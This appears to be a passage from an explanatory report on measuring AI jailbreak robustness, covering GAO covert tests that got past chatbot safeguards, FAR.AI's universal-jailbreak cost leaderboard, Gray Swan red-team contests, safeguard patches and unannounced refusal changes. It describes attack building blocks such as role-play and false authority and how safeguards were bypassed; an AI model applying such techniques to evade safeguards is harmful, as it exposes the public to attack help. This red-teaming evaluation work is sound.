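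### Testing the finished product

Unlike Cisco, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested finished products with all their safeguards in place. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), released in November 2026, describes covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. The two scenarios were an attack with an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

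The testers got feasible plans from all four products, each in less than 12 hours. Their prompts set off safeguards in every product, including refusals, removal of information and account suspensions, but each time the testers got around them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, which is a much stricter test of success than a judge's verdict that a response looks harmful. The information was not new, but the products put it together within hours, which GAO says would otherwise take weeks or months.

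The tests are strong evidence that the safeguards on these four products could not reliably stop a determined person. Cisco's design can't establish this because it leaves out the safeguards the product adds around the model and doesn't require testers to keep an account open. But success after hours of work isn't a rate per attempt, so it can't be compared with an attack success rate (ASR).

The results also reveal little about the models, because when a safeguard fails in a finished product, the tester can't tell whether the weak point was the filter, the system prompt or the model. The results don't show which product is safest either. GAO randomly assigned each product to one of the two scenarios and reported the results under the letters A to D, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Random assignment prevents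 the testers from choosing a scenario to suit a product, but with only two products per scenario, a difference in results could be due to chance in a particular test. A fair ranking would require testing every product on both scenarios many times.

Standardized grades for products are easier to compare but cover less. Conley and Chang point out that AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, uses only single-turn prompts and that its developers limit it to hazards in the content of a response. A bank assistant could therefore get a good grade even if it refuses a blunt request but gives in after ten messages, or sends money to the wrong account without writing anything harmful.

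### What a buyer has to test again

Large differences in a published comparison are more likely than small ones to carry over to a product. In Wang and colleagues' study, the systems' scores on a test of factual knowledge ranged from about 12% to 63%, and the API and app rankings had a correlation of 0.96. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was only 0.11. In Cisco's single-turn test, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 2.74% against GPT-5.4 and 64.91% against Nova Micro. By the same reasoning, Claude's lead over Nova Micro is much more likely to carry over to a product than its lead over GPT-5.4. A filter would have to catch about 97% of the successful attacks against Nova Micro, and none of those against Claude, to bring Nova Micro down to Claude's rate.

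A company choosing between two models can use the kinds of attack that succeeded in the comparison as a list of what to try first. It should not assume the success rates will apply to its own product, because they depend on the system prompt, the filters and how the model is accessed. It should run both models inside that product, with the system prompt and filters it intends to use, and record which layer stopped each attack. Otherwise, it may credit the model with refusals that came from a filter and lose those refusals when it changes providers.

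If the output filters read only the response, a buyer can do part of this by collecting each bare model's responses once and running them through several filters, without querying the models again. This gives each filter's catch rate on each model's own failures, the rate that determined the result in the example of models A and B. It doesn't test what happens when an attacker notices the filter and rewrites the prompt.

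The test needs enough prompts to measure the failure rates that remain once the filter is in place. Two hundred prompts are too few to distinguish a product that fails 5% of the time from one that fails 2% of the time, because the confidence interval for the difference would have a half-width of about 3.6 points without pairing. With 1,000 prompts, the half-width would be about 1.6 points. The company also needs a sample of its customers' ordinary messages, because harmless requests to a bank differ from harmless requests to a biology lab, and filters make different mistakes on each.

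Some of the information has to come from the providers. Conley and Chang propose that providers publish the effects of reasoning modes, temperature and guardrail levels on safety, as they already publish benchmark scores for capability. With these figures, a buyer could rule out bad configurations before testing. The buyer would still need to repeat the test after any change to the system prompt, the filters or the host. They would also need to repeat it from time to time even if they had changed nothing, because a developer may update a model without announcing it.

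## Attackers who adapt and models that change

A snapshot such as Cisco's tests a fixed attacker against a fixed model, but outside the study both keep changing. Cisco's multi-turn attacker adapts to replies within a conversation but doesn't learn from one conversation to the next, whereas a person can read about a new jailbreak on a forum and come back a month later to try it. The developer can also change the service behind a model's name at any time.

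### What a low rate on known attacks can mean

A model may have a low attack success rate (ASR) on an attack set because it is good at recognizing harmful requests however people phrase them, or because its developer has seen these particular attacks and blocked them. The ASR alone isn't enough to tell which.

Anthropic's June 2026 fix to Claude Fable 5 targeted one attack technique. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic considers the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. But a test set built around the technique would have shown a large improvement, without showing whether Fable 5 had become harder to attack in other ways.

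Developers also patch jailbreaks that circulate in public. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) therefore expected exact copies of public prompts to work poorly, so they mostly kept the idea behind each attack and wrote new prompts around it. Galisai and colleagues got much higher success rates by rewording familiar requests, which also suggests that a low success rate on known wording may not hold for new wording.

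A second, private set of comparable prompts can also reveal patching. MLCommons uses one to check for overfitting. If a model's ASR falls from 20% to 5% in a year on the old set but is still 18% on the private set, most of the improvement is limited to prompts the developer could have seen.

### The cost of finding a reusable attack

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works reliably. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, compares such a jailbreak to a reusable key.

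The researchers collected 67 building blocks, such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The researchers first tested every attack on eight requests per domain. They tested those that succeeded on at least half on 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half on the full set of 72.

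| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

The $58 figure is the amount spent on random search against Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks the search found. Timm and colleagues count any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and their random search found none for biology. The launch post, however, describes $58 as the price of an attack that works in every domain.

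For the two strongest models, only a lower bound can be reported, not an average. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of all such attacks do, though that could still mean up to 300,000 working attacks out of 100 million. Timm and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate that a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost at least $14,200 to find. They give the same figure for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where the search also found nothing. The bound therefore reflects how far the search went, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

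### What a cost adds, and what it depends on

An ASR averages over attacks, but the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak depends on whether any single attack works reliably. Suppose two models each have an ASR of 5%. Against model A, 50 of 1,000 attacks work on every request and the others never work. Against model B, every attack works on 5% of requests. A random search would find a universal jailbreak for A after about 20 attacks but would never find one for B. Model A is therefore more dangerous if an attacker needs help with a long project. An attacker who wants one answer and can keep trying different attacks will probably succeed against either model.

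Timm and colleagues calculate the dollar figure from the number of tokens used and the developer's API prices. A developer could therefore halve the figure by halving its prices, without changing the model's safeguards. Timm and colleagues also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they don't count the attacker's time.

The attacker's skill also makes a large difference. Of the random attacks, 6.3% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 1.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the expert's attacks, 77% were universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini. Grok therefore looks 3.5 times as vulnerable as Gemini to the random attacks but only 1.7 times as vulnerable to the expert's.

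The estimated cost also depends on the method of calculation. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the launch post gives an average cost of $24. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find and confirm one jailbreak, adjusted for near-duplicates. That estimate was $206, or $954 without a cheap first screening. Cyber was Grok's cheapest domain by the first method, but by the second it was the most expensive of the four in which the search had found anything. The ranking of the models was the same under every method the team tried, so it is more reliable than the dollar figures.

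### Limits of the FAR.AI test

The launch post calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", mainly because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that repeatedly query a model and adjust to its responses. These attacks cost too much to run at this scale, but they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore reflect only attacks written in advance.

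The judge also missed 23.6% of the responses that people considered successful jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others. If it missed successes at the same rate for every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured rate of 75%. In biology, the judge missed 33%, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% on average and usually fall short of 75%. The judge may do better on the most effective attacks, since the expert's set produced ten universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no biology jailbreaks is weaker evidence of safety than finding no cyber ones, because the judge missed 11% of successes in cyber.

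FAR.AI used the same attacks, requests and judge for every model, but some settings differed, although it describes the conditions as identical. Responses could be up to 8,192 tokens long for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 128,000 for the two strongest models, which also ran at a lower reasoning level in the first stage. Timm and colleagues found possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the shorter limit and expected lower reasoning to make a model easier to break. These differences therefore can't easily explain why the search found so many jailbreaks for two models and none for the others.

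### Letting people attack freely

Contests include people who study a model's responses and think of new attacks, whereas FAR.AI's test does not. The company Gray Swan runs such contests and markets them to AI developers, as its *Test Safety at Scale* shows, so it has a commercial interest in this kind of testing.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the results of a public contest held from November 16 to 27, 2026. The 4,508 participants sent about 5.7 million messages to 26 models without knowing which was which. They achieved 157,308 breaks (successful attacks), or 2.8% of messages, and about a quarter of the participants achieved at least one. Among the 24 ranked models, the break rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

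Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt, so ten messages that lead to one break give a rate of 10%, even if the attacker planned them as a single attack. In an earlier contest, Gray Swan recorded 4,389 successes, which is about 7% of the 64,844 submissions but 0.7% of the 606,345 responses the models produced. The 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra therefore can't be compared with Cisco's single-turn rates, where each attempt is a complete attack.

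Gray Swan's summary of the November contest also does not show how the attempts were spread over the models, or how skilled the people attacking each one were. Its earlier contests were not designed to equalize effort across models. According to the Gray Swan rules, one contest paid prizes for the most breaks, did not count repeat breaks of the same behavior on the same model, and settled ties by speed. It also paid a bonus to the first person to break a model on every target behavior. Under the rules of another, the first 50 newcomers to score a break were offered $100 each, and participants could not share their breaks until 30 days after the contest ended.

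Incentives like these can shift the comparison in either direction. A newcomer hoping for a quick $100 has reason to look for the weakest model, while an expert may spend days on a strong one to win the bonus. Strong models will look less safe than they would against the average participant if experts concentrate on them, and safer if newcomers send them most of their hopeless attempts. Differences in effort alone probably can't explain the 38-fold gap between the top and bottom of the November ranking, but they might explain a gap between 1% and 2%. Assigning participants to models at random, as Ganguli and colleagues did in 2022, would make smaller gaps easier to interpret.

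Participants also learn during a contest. In the earlier one with 64,844 submissions, they could see the system prompts, the models' reasoning, the judges' criteria and feedback on their scores. Learning helps them find weaknesses that a fixed attack set would miss, but it also means their success rate may be higher on the last day than on the first, even if the models haven't changed.

Break rates from different contests don't reliably measure progress. Gray Swan (2025) reported 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, in a spring 2025 contest. The rate in a November 2026 contest was lower, at 2.8%, but the models, participants and target behaviors had changed, so the drop doesn't show that models became safer.

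| Design | What it holds equal | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set (Cisco) | Single prompts or, in conversations, the attacker's procedure; the scoring | Share of attacks that succeed | Attacks invented later, and attackers who learn between conversations |
| Cost search (FAR.AI) | The pool of attacks, the harmful requests, the judge and the 75% threshold | Cost of finding a reusable jailbreak | Attacks that adapt to the model, and the attacker's time |
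| Open contest (Gray Swan) | The contest period and the anonymity of the models, but not necessarily the effort spent on each | Share of messages that lead to a break | How much of a gap comes from who attacked which model |

One design can also supply attacks for another. Gray Swan uses attacks from its contests in its private benchmarks. This keeps a fixed set up to date, but may disadvantage the models those attacks first succeeded against.

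### Changes under the same name

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and suspended access on June 12 because of US export controls. It restored access on July 1 with the new classifier, which also flagged more harmless requests. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13. On August 7, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards. Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that this cut the number of biology requests passed to a less capable model by about 85% in its own testing. FAR.AI's biology result therefore describes a version of the service that existed for about five weeks. The August change was meant to reduce false alarms and may not have helped attackers, but only a new test could show that.

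Anthropic announced those changes, but a developer can also make changes that users can't see. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it would covertly limit the model's usefulness for some AI research. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would work by methods such as modifying prompts. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had dropped the covert approach after criticism. The policy wasn't about jailbreaks, but it shows that a tester may be measuring a modified model without knowing it.

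Researchers have directly observed unannounced changes in refusals. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models every two weeks to repeat the same Wikipedia pages, using fixed versions so that later edits couldn't affect the results. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%.

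The rise from 0% to 20% came from only two pages, so Dai and colleagues checked whether chance could explain the changes. GPT-4.1 had also begun to refuse more abortion pages, and they sent it some of those pages another 100 times each. It explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular rounds. One try per page can therefore miss a refusal that happens most of the time. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals of abortion pages probably did increase.

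The study shows that a model's refusals can change within weeks while its name stays the same. An outsider can't tell whether the developer altered the model, a filter or something else in the service. The study used ordinary encyclopedia texts, so it doesn't show that resistance to attacks changed.

Developers usually give a new version of a model a new name, but the old version may soon become unavailable. Testers can compare the two on new attacks only while both are available. After that, they have only the old version's stored responses. Timm and colleagues tested both Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. None of the ten universal biology jailbreaks that the expert's attacks found in Grok 4.3 worked on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, in every other domain.

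### The same prompts or fresh ones

To track a model over time, a tester can rerun the same prompts or draw new ones for each round. Rerunning them keeps the difficulty constant, but the prompts may leak or developers may patch the model against them. Fresh prompts avoid this if they are really new, but one batch may be harder than another.

A small public study shows how much the batch can matter. For Naik (2026), in *Responsible AI Model Evaluations*, each run drew 500 prompts per model from a larger collection, of which 400 were attacks and 100 were harmless. Naik calls it a nine-week study, though its nine runs took place over six weeks. Two of them were only two days apart:

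| Model | ASR on April 12 | ASR on April 14 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.50% | 4.25% | −3.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.00% | 2.75% | −4.25 |
| GPT-4o | 6.50% | 3.25% | −3.25 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 10.00% | 5.50% | −4.50 |

Probably the second batch was easier or the judging changed, because Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have both made their models much safer in the same two days. Naik also attributes much of the variation between runs to the choice of prompts. The gap between GPT-4o Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed, from 3.00 points to 2.75, so comparing models within a run was more reliable here than comparing one model across runs.

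With 400 attacks and an attack success rate of about 6%, chance alone can move a model's rate by about 3.3 percentage points between two independent batches. If the tester reran the same attacks and 4% of the results changed, this margin would be about 2 points.

Averages over several runs can also mislead if the easier runs didn't include every model. Naik ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash first, with an average of 3.79% over six runs, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 4.00% over five. Gemini's extra run was on April 17, when its rate was only 2.50%. Over the five runs that included both models, Gemini averaged 4.05% and Claude 4.00%, so they were practically tied.

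A fresh sample protects against leaks only if the tester takes it from a private pool or writes new prompts. Naik's collection combines 37 existing public test sets, including HarmBench, so developers could have trained their models on any of them.

The judge can also change over time, particularly if it is a commercial service. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Pozzobon, which found that scores from Perspective API, a service that rates how toxic a text is, changed enough between periods to alter the ranking of models. The survey concludes that such systems need continuous monitoring.

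A tester with enough resources can combine both approaches by sending every model the same private prompts in each round, along with a batch of fresh ones. If ASR falls only on the repeated prompts, the likely reason is patching or leaked prompts. If every model's ASR falls only on the fresh prompts, the new batch was probably easier to resist. To check whether the judge has changed, the tester can have it rescore a sample of stored responses from the first round.
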